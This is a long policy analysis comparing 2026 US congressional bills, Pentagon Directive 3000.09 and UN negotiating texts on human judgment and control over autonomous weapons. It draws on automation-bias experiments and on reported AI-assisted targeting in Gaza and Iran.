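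The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the NDAA is more detailed. As Liang describes it, the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a little stronger than the directive, which mainly requires a design that allows such judgment. The draft also lists what the weapons need:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end the engagement;
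- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of how the system selected its targets.

A drone with a live video feed and an abort button could meet the first two requirements. The fail-safe requirement is harder to interpret, because jamming can prevent an operator from taking manual control even when the drone is working properly. The drone could climb to look for a signal, fly home or circle until the link returns, but no one can control it while it is jammed.

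The committee also adopted Mark Kelly's phrase, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that his provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the military term for the steps of an attack. But the wording Liang quotes would only require the department to design and use its systems in a way that "enables" commanders and operators to exercise this responsibility. A commander could arguably do so by setting the terms of a mission and being accountable for the result, even if nobody approved the particular strike.

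### A designated commander and a lost-communications rule

Adam Schiff's HALO Act says much more about who must decide. For each weapon that it covers, a "designated commander" would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The word "control" is new compared with the directive, and so is the duty of one identifiable officer to exercise it. (That officer would also be accountable for the result.)

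The bill defines this commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command who has authority over the weapon. Taken literally, this definition could mean a general on another continent rather than a captain who knows the area. But the bill allows the department to designate a commander for a "class of engagements", so the general would not have to consider each strike. Such a class could presumably be attacks on launchers in one district. That would make the bill's standard closer to the directive's than one would expect from the word "control".

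The HALO Act's limits on the weapon are firmer. Designers would have to build it to finish an engagement within a designated time and area and against a "designated set of potential targets", and it could not expand those limits without explicit human authorization. If it could not stay within them, it would have to stop until an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem. Under the U.S. Senate text, that evaluation would have to assess what went wrong and recommend changes before preparations for the engagement restart. The directive lets a weapon continue after "additional operator input", which might be one quick message.

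One clause in this part of the bill requires the commander's review before a weapon attacks new targets, expands its area or takes actions "contravening applicable law". Read alone, the clause could seem to allow an unlawful attack after review. This is probably careless drafting, since other parts of the bill forbid unlawful uses of AI.

The bill also bars any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that is, or is part of, an uncrewed platform from selecting and attacking new targets when communications are "degraded or lost". It may still attack targets that an authorized operator has already selected. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but the current version, from 2023, does not. It treats jamming and degraded communications only as possible causes of failure, and requires developers to reduce the risk of unintended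 attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

Schiff's rule leaves unclear which weapons count as uncrewed platforms and, more importantly, whether an operator can select a whole category of targets in advance. A reusable drone is clearly an uncrewed platform, and a circling munition probably is, but an ordinary guided missile may not be. The rule prohibits attacks on individual targets, specific groups and "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. The department could argue that an order to attack any launcher of a certain model selects a type, so a drone may keep attacking such launchers after losing contact. On a stricter reading, each launcher is also an individual target, so an operator must have selected that particular one. This reading fits the wording better, because the rule lists individual targets separately from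 types. It also gives the rule a purpose, since the department could otherwise avoid it by giving a broad order before takeoff.

"Degraded" is also broad, because the bill doesn't specify how poor the connection must be before the rule applies. On a battlefield with constant jamming, a link may be slow or intermittent for most of a flight.

### The Beyer bill's options and its second source

The "or" in Don Beyer's requirement of "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" would let the department choose among three rather different arrangements. For example:

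- a major watches twelve drones on a screen and can halt any of them;
- a colonel approves a three-hour mission against a type of vehicle;
- an operator approves each strike after looking at the target.

Only the last of these ensures that a person decides on every strike. In a press release that Axios quoted, Beyer said no machine should have the power to decide by itself to kill a person. The first two do not clearly prevent that, because the major may fail to notice an attack in time and the colonel never sees the target. The department could reasonably interpret "oversight" and "approval" more strictly in its own rules, but the quoted words don't require it to.

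A second requirement may have more practical effect. Axios reports that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment. If a program labels a shape under some trees as a launcher, the commander might ask a scout to look at it or wait for an intercepted radio message. This check can catch errors the program would keep repeating, such as mistaking a certain kind of farm truck for a launcher.

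The check is useful only if the second source has different information. An analyst who looks at the same blurred video as the AI is arguably a non-AI source, but may make the same mistake. Old records can also be wrong. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a 2026 strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that outdated information had led Maven to target the site, which had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. Palantir, which makes Maven, has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If Baker is right, a check against the same outdated database would have repeated the error, but a recent photograph of the playground might have exposed it.

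The sponsors may have limited the rule to five years because they expect the software to be reliable enough by then, or because they want Congress to reconsider the rule after some experience. But the danger of relying on one faulty source won't necessarily end after five years, especially if commanders have become used to trusting the program.

### Human judgement and control in Geneva

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems revised its human-control standard several times in the last year of its work. Its December 2025 draft states that "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" allows roughly the same flexibility as "appropriate levels" in the US directive, but the directive's main standard does not include the word "control".

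The December draft lists measures that states "should" take:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission;
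- make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" give it a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A July version dropped the restriction to military objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it and to specify military objectives "by nature", the limit the ICRC had proposed in 2021. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard but, unlike a tank, it becomes civilian again once they leave, and a weapon that searches for "buses used by the enemy" may strike after they have left.

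In the experts' final week of meetings, which began on 31 August, the Chair proposed changing the main phrase from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" would then describe only judgment, so the control could come from a device such as a digital boundary that a drone cannot cross. Britain supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of a wider set of controls. Israel also welcomed it because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan replied that people set the boundary, the time limit and the target profile, and that the new phrase could imply that a machine controls itself. Norway was also sceptical, but would accept the new order if the other paragraphs preserved the substance of human control.

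States disagreed more seriously about whether a decision before launch is enough. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" if they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Norway objected that the law of armed conflict requires constant care to spare civilians, so commanders must sometimes reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate distinguished acting with care from having the capacity to act, and feared that a state could make a careful prediction and then have no duty to be able to restrain the weapon.

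Ireland had proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Norway's version added cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment. Israel opposed even the Chair's milder wording because it might require a human determination for each use. It wanted the text to focus on whether the attack was lawful and leave the process to states.

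Delegations also argued over whether the measures were duties or examples. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate". Bangladesh warned against "turning essential safeguards into options". The ICRC said the measures were already modest because they set no maximum area or duration. It joined Norway, Nigeria and others in asking the Chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which he had dropped when he removed the broader "scale of operation" from the proposal.

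The new word order seems to have prevailed. In the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair lists a requirement of control and human judgment among the elements the group adopted on 4 September. Just before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control", according to another automatic transcript. It also understood the measure on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within limits a person had authorized. Russia later told the preparatory meeting that human control is important, but that states should choose its form.

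Campaigners who instead want "meaningful human control" generally mean that a person must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to make a real decision, and must be able to act on it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with such control. The programme on the UN disarmament office's page for the experts' meeting (UNODA, 2026) includes an outside event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

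Opponents reply that nobody has agreed on what makes control meaningful, and that existing law regulates attacks without requiring a particular relationship between a person and a machine. The ICRC took a position in between, telling the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Near a village, controlling the effects would probably require a person able to stop the weapon, or a much shorter time limit than at sea.

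### A 30-minute search without a radio link

In this hypothetical case, a brigade releases a loitering munition at 2:00 p.m. over a five-kilometre square of farmland. The commander has ordered it to attack one mobile launcher of a certain model and to deactivate itself at 2:30 if it finds none. Analysts watched the fields all morning and saw no civilians outside the village at the edge of the area. At 2:08 jamming cuts the radio link, and at 2:19 the software finds a launcher that no person has seen. For the table, we assume that the munition has passed any weapons review that the text requires.

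| Standard | May it attack at 2:19? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | The attack is within the intended time, area and type of target |
| Slotkin bill | Unclear | "Supervision" may or may not have to continue after launch |
| Senate committee's NDAA draft | Probably | The munition had means of supervision and intervention, but its fail-safe cannot give anyone manual control during jamming |
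| Gillibrand bill | Only with approval from Congress | The bill bans the system otherwise |
| HALO Act | No, on the stricter reading | No operator selected this launcher before the link failed |
| Beyer bill | Probably not for the first five years | The commander approved the mission, but nobody can check the new target |
| December 2025 rolling text | Yes | The mission has limits and the munition can deactivate itself |
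| Norway's proposed wording | Yes, if no change requires a new judgment | The commander cannot act on a reassessment after 2:08 |
| Meaningful human control | Disputed | Many advocates would require the ability to intervene, at least near a village |

Under the directive, combatant commanders must use a weapon consistently with its approval. If officials had approved the munition only for supervised use, that approval would not allow commanders to let it continue after losing the link. Losing the link would not by itself end the mission if the approval covered unsupervised searches.

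Under the Beyer bill, the department could claim that a target must be checked against a second source only when software recommends that target to a person. This reading would exempt a munition that attacks without making a recommendation. That would be strange, because the bill would then not require a second source when no officer is available to review the target.

Suppose a school bus breaks down beside the launcher at 2:17. Under the directive and the December rolling text, much depends on what the commander could have foreseen at 2:00. If the road was a regular school route, a 30-minute search may have been reckless from the start. If the road had been closed for weeks, the decision may have been reasonable even though the result is terrible. Under Norway's wording, which covers this case more directly, the bus's arrival calls for a new judgment, but the commander has no way to put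 one into effect.

Schiff's lost-communications rule doesn't necessarily protect the children. If an operator had selected this launcher at 2:05, while the link worked, the munition could still attack it at 2:19, because the target would not be new. Another clause requires a commander's review before an action "likely to result in unintended engagement", which includes unlawful levels of civilian harm. But the munition would have to recognize that the bus might contain children and then hold off because it couldn't reach the commander, which is much harder than recognizing a launcher.

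### Jamming and speed

The main military objection to a lost-communications rule is that it helps an enemy with a jammer. If American drones stop looking for targets whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect its launchers by jamming them. An opponent without such a rule could keep searching when its own drones were jammed. The rule would also stop the drones' searches where they are most useful, over well-defended areas that are dangerous for crewed aircraft.

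Supporters of the rule can answer that it leaves some options. An operator can select a launcher before the drone enters the jammed area, and the drone can then complete the attack alone. Both sides in Ukraine also control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot disrupt, though a cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Neither helps much against a launcher that is still hidden when the link fails. In that case the rule does create a real military disadvantage, and its supporters have to argue that the protection for civilians justifies it. Their best argument is that jamming also cuts off the commander's information, so nobody knows whether a bus has arrived.

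In Geneva, Singapore's delegate raised the separate problem of speed, giving the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. He said a person could not intervene meaningfully in that time, and that a duty to be able to do so throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that its wording required people to be able to apply a judgment whenever the law required them to make one, but did not require constant direct control. A ship's crew, for example, could leave its gun in automatic mode during a missile attack, but would have to be able to switch it off when an airliner approached.

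Norway's answer works fairly well for a gun with a crew beside it. It is less helpful for a drone whose radio link is jammed, because the crew can't switch the drone off. Limits built into the drone are more useful in that case. Norway's delegate described a cap on the number of engagements before someone must authorize more as "a very practical way" to keep a weapon's results in line with the commander's intent. With a cap of one, a drone that mistakes farm trucks for launchers can destroy only one truck before it needs permission again, even if radio contact is never restored.

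## Whether human approval amounts to control

A person who approves a target can stop a mistake only if they have the time and good information needed to notice it and are willing to disagree with the software. Most of the American and UN texts require approval or supervision but address these conditions much less. The evidence on how people behave comes from survey experiments and, less reliably, from press reports about Gaza and Iran.

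### Automation bias

People often rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. This tendency, called automation bias, can persist "even in the face of contradictory information", according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). It leads to errors of commission, such as an officer bombing a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as an officer overlooking a launcher in plain view because the software raised no alert.

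During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. So a rule that simply taught officers to distrust software could also lead to deaths.

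### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

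Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

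The measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the AI but not whether they relied on it too much. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so following advice from a well-tested system was often sensible. They also deferred to people. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst.

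In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they looked separately at wrong advice, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

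These rates may understate how often wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer. Each civilian had five easy rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine possible conditions, which makes about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If they did, people who answered correctly and then received wrong advice switched more often than the percentages suggest, because advice that matches a right answer can't talk anyone out of it. The same problem affects the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, since many participants may have kept an answer that already matched the advice.

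The paper's main conclusion, that cadets are less prone to automation bias than comparable civilians, is still fairly well supported, but the reason for the difference is less clear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

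Both experiments also differ from real targeting in ways that probably matter. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a ranked target list sees the software's answer first. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how people respond to advice ten hours into a night shift. It also tested only errors of commission.

Research outside the military gives some reason for optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. Military officers also have a stake in their decisions,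 since an error could mean bombing a school. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when their software is consistently very accurate. Users of better software may therefore be less prepared for its failures.

### Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the officers, the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

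The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence in an identification that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, because Abraham's sources are anonymous and the military does not appear to have published records of review times. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, when a commander accepts weak identifications in advance, an officer who spends ten minutes on each file may still approve many of the wrong people, because their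 files meet the standard.

### Approving a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and about 13,000 in the first month. Maven is a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets, rank them and pair them with munitions. Kahn and colleagues note that before the Iran war, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

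One person approving 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 167 hours of work, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Approvers working without a break for 24 hours | Approvers in eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
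| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |

Officers in the Iran campaign may have had more than 86 seconds per target, because the Pentagon has many officers who can review targets and had selected many of the first day's targets long before. If seven officers had spread the same reviews over the two days before the attack, they could have spent about 20 minutes on each target. Officers have much less time for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that has just left its shelter. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to check intelligence is "exceedingly small", though he gave no figure.

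Twenty-one officers are not many for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. So a shortage of review time on this scale would be mostly a staffing decision, and a government could fix it fairly cheaply. But even with ten minutes to read a file, an officer will still approve the wrong building if the file is out of date and nobody has taken a new photograph.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, which is lower than some other counts. The site had once belonged to a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015 and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 11 March several newspapers were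 reporting that the United States had probably carried out the strike using outdated targeting data. People who knew about the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had not yet established who failed to verify the data.

Journalists' sources disagree about AI's part in the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. They say the compound was probably on a list that US Central Command had built over decades, and military lawyers would have examined it. Reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but the sources did not know whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely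 to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

Later reports described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September Bloomberg also described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. The review found that old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI all contributed to the strike, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir denies that there is any evidence against its software.

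Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

These accounts may all be partly true. Analysts could have failed to update a database, Maven could have recommended a site from it, and officials in a hurry could have approved the recommendation without checking how old the information was. If CNN's sources are right, automation bias is not a complete explanation, because the officials accepted one output of their software and ignored another. The word "expediency" suggests that they were short of time, or thought they were.

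Most accounts of the strike that hit the school in Minab agree that a person was involved in the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same post, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If they are right, having a human in the loop did not prevent the strike from hitting the school.

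As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Members of Congress demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the review had been almost finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on officials' accounts to reporters, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave it.

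### Whether software could do better alone

Some people draw the opposite lesson from such cases. People get tired, frightened and bored, and the crew of the Vincennes made a fatal mistake that their computer had not made. Well-tested software could compare new and old images of every site on a list of 1,000, which no team of analysts has time to do. If it also made fewer mistakes than people, requiring a person to approve each target could add errors as well as remove them. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

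The older evidence on military software is less favourable. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best systems can do in December 2026. They also do not measure wrongful strikes, because analysts may correct a wrong label before anyone acts on it.

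The useful comparison is between three arrangements on the same cases: people alone, software alone, and people who approve the software's choices. Comparing only the software's accuracy with an analyst's would not settle the argument, because a person who makes different mistakes from the software can improve on it even if the person is less accurate overall. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If unhurried reviewers catch 16 of them, four wrongful strikes remain. If reviewers with 86 seconds per target catch only four, 16 remain, and their approval has added little. These catch rates are invented, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the real ones.

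Militaries could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting false targets in exercises, such as a school with an old military label, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their X-ray staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. The exercises would have to include tired people, bad weather and enemy deception. They would also have to count the lawful targets that reviewers wrongly reject, because a reviewer could catch every false target by rejecting everything.

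Data from real operations are just as important. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. By early July, the military had not begun a standard review of all the intelligence relevant to the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources in a report carried by Egypt Independent. Without such reviews, nobody can calculate how often people or software choose the wrong building.

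A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. If people working slowly strike 100 targets and get 5 per cent wrong, they make five mistakes. If software makes it possible to strike 1,000 targets and 2 per cent are wrong, there are 20 mistakes. Testing accuracy cannot settle whether the extra 900 strikes are worth that harm, which is a military and moral question.

### Which provisions would help

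Some of the rules address these problems fairly directly. The Beyer bill, for example, would require a check against a non-AI source, though the check would work better if the bill also specified how recent the source must be.

The training and interface rules in Directive 3000.09 do not extend to target-list software like Maven, where an officer may approve hundreds of recommendations. The most direct provision on the subject is in the May 2025 UN draft, which called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but the draft does not cover such software either. The non-binding Political Declaration covers military AI generally and calls on states to reduce automation bias by training the people who approve its use. The cadets' results suggest but do not prove that training can help.

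Rules on how software presents its recommendations may be more dependable than training, because they still work when the user is tired. The program could prompt reviewers for their own judgment before it shows a recommendation, or block a target from being sent for approval until somebody has replaced an old image. The second measure might have helped at Minab, where users could apparently ignore the warnings. Some targeting experts also want an automatic check against public maps, according to The Decoder. Requiring the software to include explanations with its recommendations is less promising. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, and that designs work best when they make users verify the answer independently.

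Mark Kelly's incident register would show which mistakes people catch before anyone fires. To judge whether human approval works, the department would also need to log how long each person spent on a target and how often they disagreed with the software.

Other provisions do little about the quality of approval. Adam Schiff's provision for a designated commander makes it clearer who is responsible but doesn't give that officer more time. Neither does requiring "supervision", as Elissa Slotkin's bill does, or a "human-in-the-loop", as Beyer's does. An officer who approves a target every 86 seconds is in the loop and might satisfy all three provisions.

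A minimum review time would address the problem directly. Commanders would reasonably object to the same minimum for every attack, since a launcher may fire or drive away within minutes. That objection is much weaker for buildings selected months in advance. A rule could require a recent image and ten minutes of review for fixed sites, with a shorter process for moving targets and missile defence. Reviewing 1,000 fixed sites this way would require the 21 officers in the table and a good deal of satellite time.

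## Testing, approval and waivers before a weapon is fielded

Before the US Department of Defense gives a weapon to its forces, it checks that the weapon works as expected through tests, a legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, a review by three senior officials. Most of the 2026 bills would write parts of this procedure into law. They differ on who signs the approval, how long it lasts, and what happens when commanders want a weapon before the checks are finished.

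### The directive's senior review

Suppose the Army wants to buy the loitering munition from the farmland example, which can search for launchers without a radio link. The project office must first decide whether the munition needs the senior review described in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does, because the only exempt autonomous weapons are those meant for supervised defence or for non-lethal force such as jamming. A ship's gun meant for supervised defence would go through only the ordinary purchasing process, whose rules must require officials to record why it is exempt.

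Human Rights Watch complained that it is unclear who decides whether a weapon needs the review. The directive tells the military services and defence agencies to submit their own weapons, so in practice the organization that wants a weapon makes the first judgment. A working group of officials from across the department can advise the services and agencies, but only if they ask.

Three officials must approve the munition before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

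A company may have flown several prototypes before formal development begins. In a large programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. In other programmes, it begins after a review of the preliminary design. "Fielding" is defined broadly and includes making a prototype available for operational use, so the Army could not avoid the second review by calling the munition an experiment and sending it to a war.

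| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and the training have shown that they can |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or stops them or gets more operator input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check, but the demonstrations must show that operators can follow the law of war |
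| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Realistic test plans exist | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The officials must also check that any AI in the weapon will comply with the department's ethical principles. None of the checks includes a numerical pass mark. The test plans need only meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so the officials could accept one mistaken attack in 50 or insist on fewer than one in 5,000.

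The directive's testing rules apply even to weapons that do not go through the senior review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, attack its software, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first round of operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened its safety features. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states, for example from searching to attacking, may require retesting the whole system.

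A change also requires a new senior review if it is substantial enough to take the weapon outside its earlier approval. The directive lists changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. If officials approved the munition for use against launchers in open country, the Army would need a new review before using it against trucks in a city. An update that helps it recognize the same launcher in poor light might not need one.

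It is unclear how often officials have held such a review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required one for any weapon. The outlet noted that either no project had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch cites congressional researchers who, that same year, knew of no weapon that had gone through it. In January 2023 a defence official refused to discuss individual weapons. The department may have held reviews since then, but outsiders can't judge how strict the procedure is without knowing whether it has ever stopped a weapon.

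### What the bills would change

Section 4 of Adam Schiff's HALO Act would put the senior review into statute, so the department could not remove it by rewriting the directive. Under the U.S. Senate text, the same officials would sign at the same two stages but would have to check more. Before development, for instance, they would need a thorough legal analysis and a plan for testing how predictable the weapon's effects are. The directive requires only a preliminary legal review at that stage and does not mention predictability.

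The HALO Act would also narrow the exemption for defensive weapons. Under the directive, a gun protecting a base at the edge of a city does not need the senior review if a person supervises it, even if its field of fire includes dense housing. The Act would require the three officials to certify that the same gun can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in "high-clutter environments". The change is sensible because a weapon that is safe on a ship at sea may not be safe beside an apartment block.

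Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Defense would have to check whether weapons already in use comply and stop using any that don't. This check covers only the bill's rules on design, testing and prohibited uses, so an older weapon could stay in service without going through the senior review.

Kirsten Gillibrand's Senate bill requires approval from one official instead of the three the directive requires. That official, who must be at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman, must determine in writing that a high-consequence AI application meets eight requirements before it is deployed operationally. These include realistic testing, legal review, a record of known failures, and procedures for when the system breaks down. The department must complete them only "as appropriate to the application", which gives the official some discretion. Unlike the directive's review,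 this approval also covers software that recommends targets.

The department would have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment. In extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, it could wait until 48 hours after deployment if it explained why, but it would still need the written approval beforehand. The notice requirement applies to each *category* of application, so after reporting one target-recommendation program, the department could argue that the next belongs to the same category and needs no notice.

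Gillibrand's bill sets a stricter deadline for the autonomous weapons it permits, such as a ship's gun. The Secretary must send Congress a certification at least 30 days before fielding them, even in an emergency. The 48-hour provision would therefore mostly help with software.

The loitering munition would need a joint resolution of Congress, for which the bill creates a fast procedure. If a committee did not act on the resolution within 20 days, it could no longer hold it back, and the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours and could not amend it. The department's request would have to explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job and include a legal opinion on distinction and proportionality. But the bill's ban covers development as well as fielding, so Congress might have to decide before there was a finished munition to test.

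Under the U.S. Senate text of Mark Kelly's bill, no weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision could enter service until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified it. The director's office judges new weapons independently of the officials who buy them. Before certification, a separate team would have to try to defeat the weapon, for example by jamming its radio or feeding it false signals. The certification would also require retesting after any significant software update or change of environment. Within 18 months, the director would have to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for how well people and the weapon work together.

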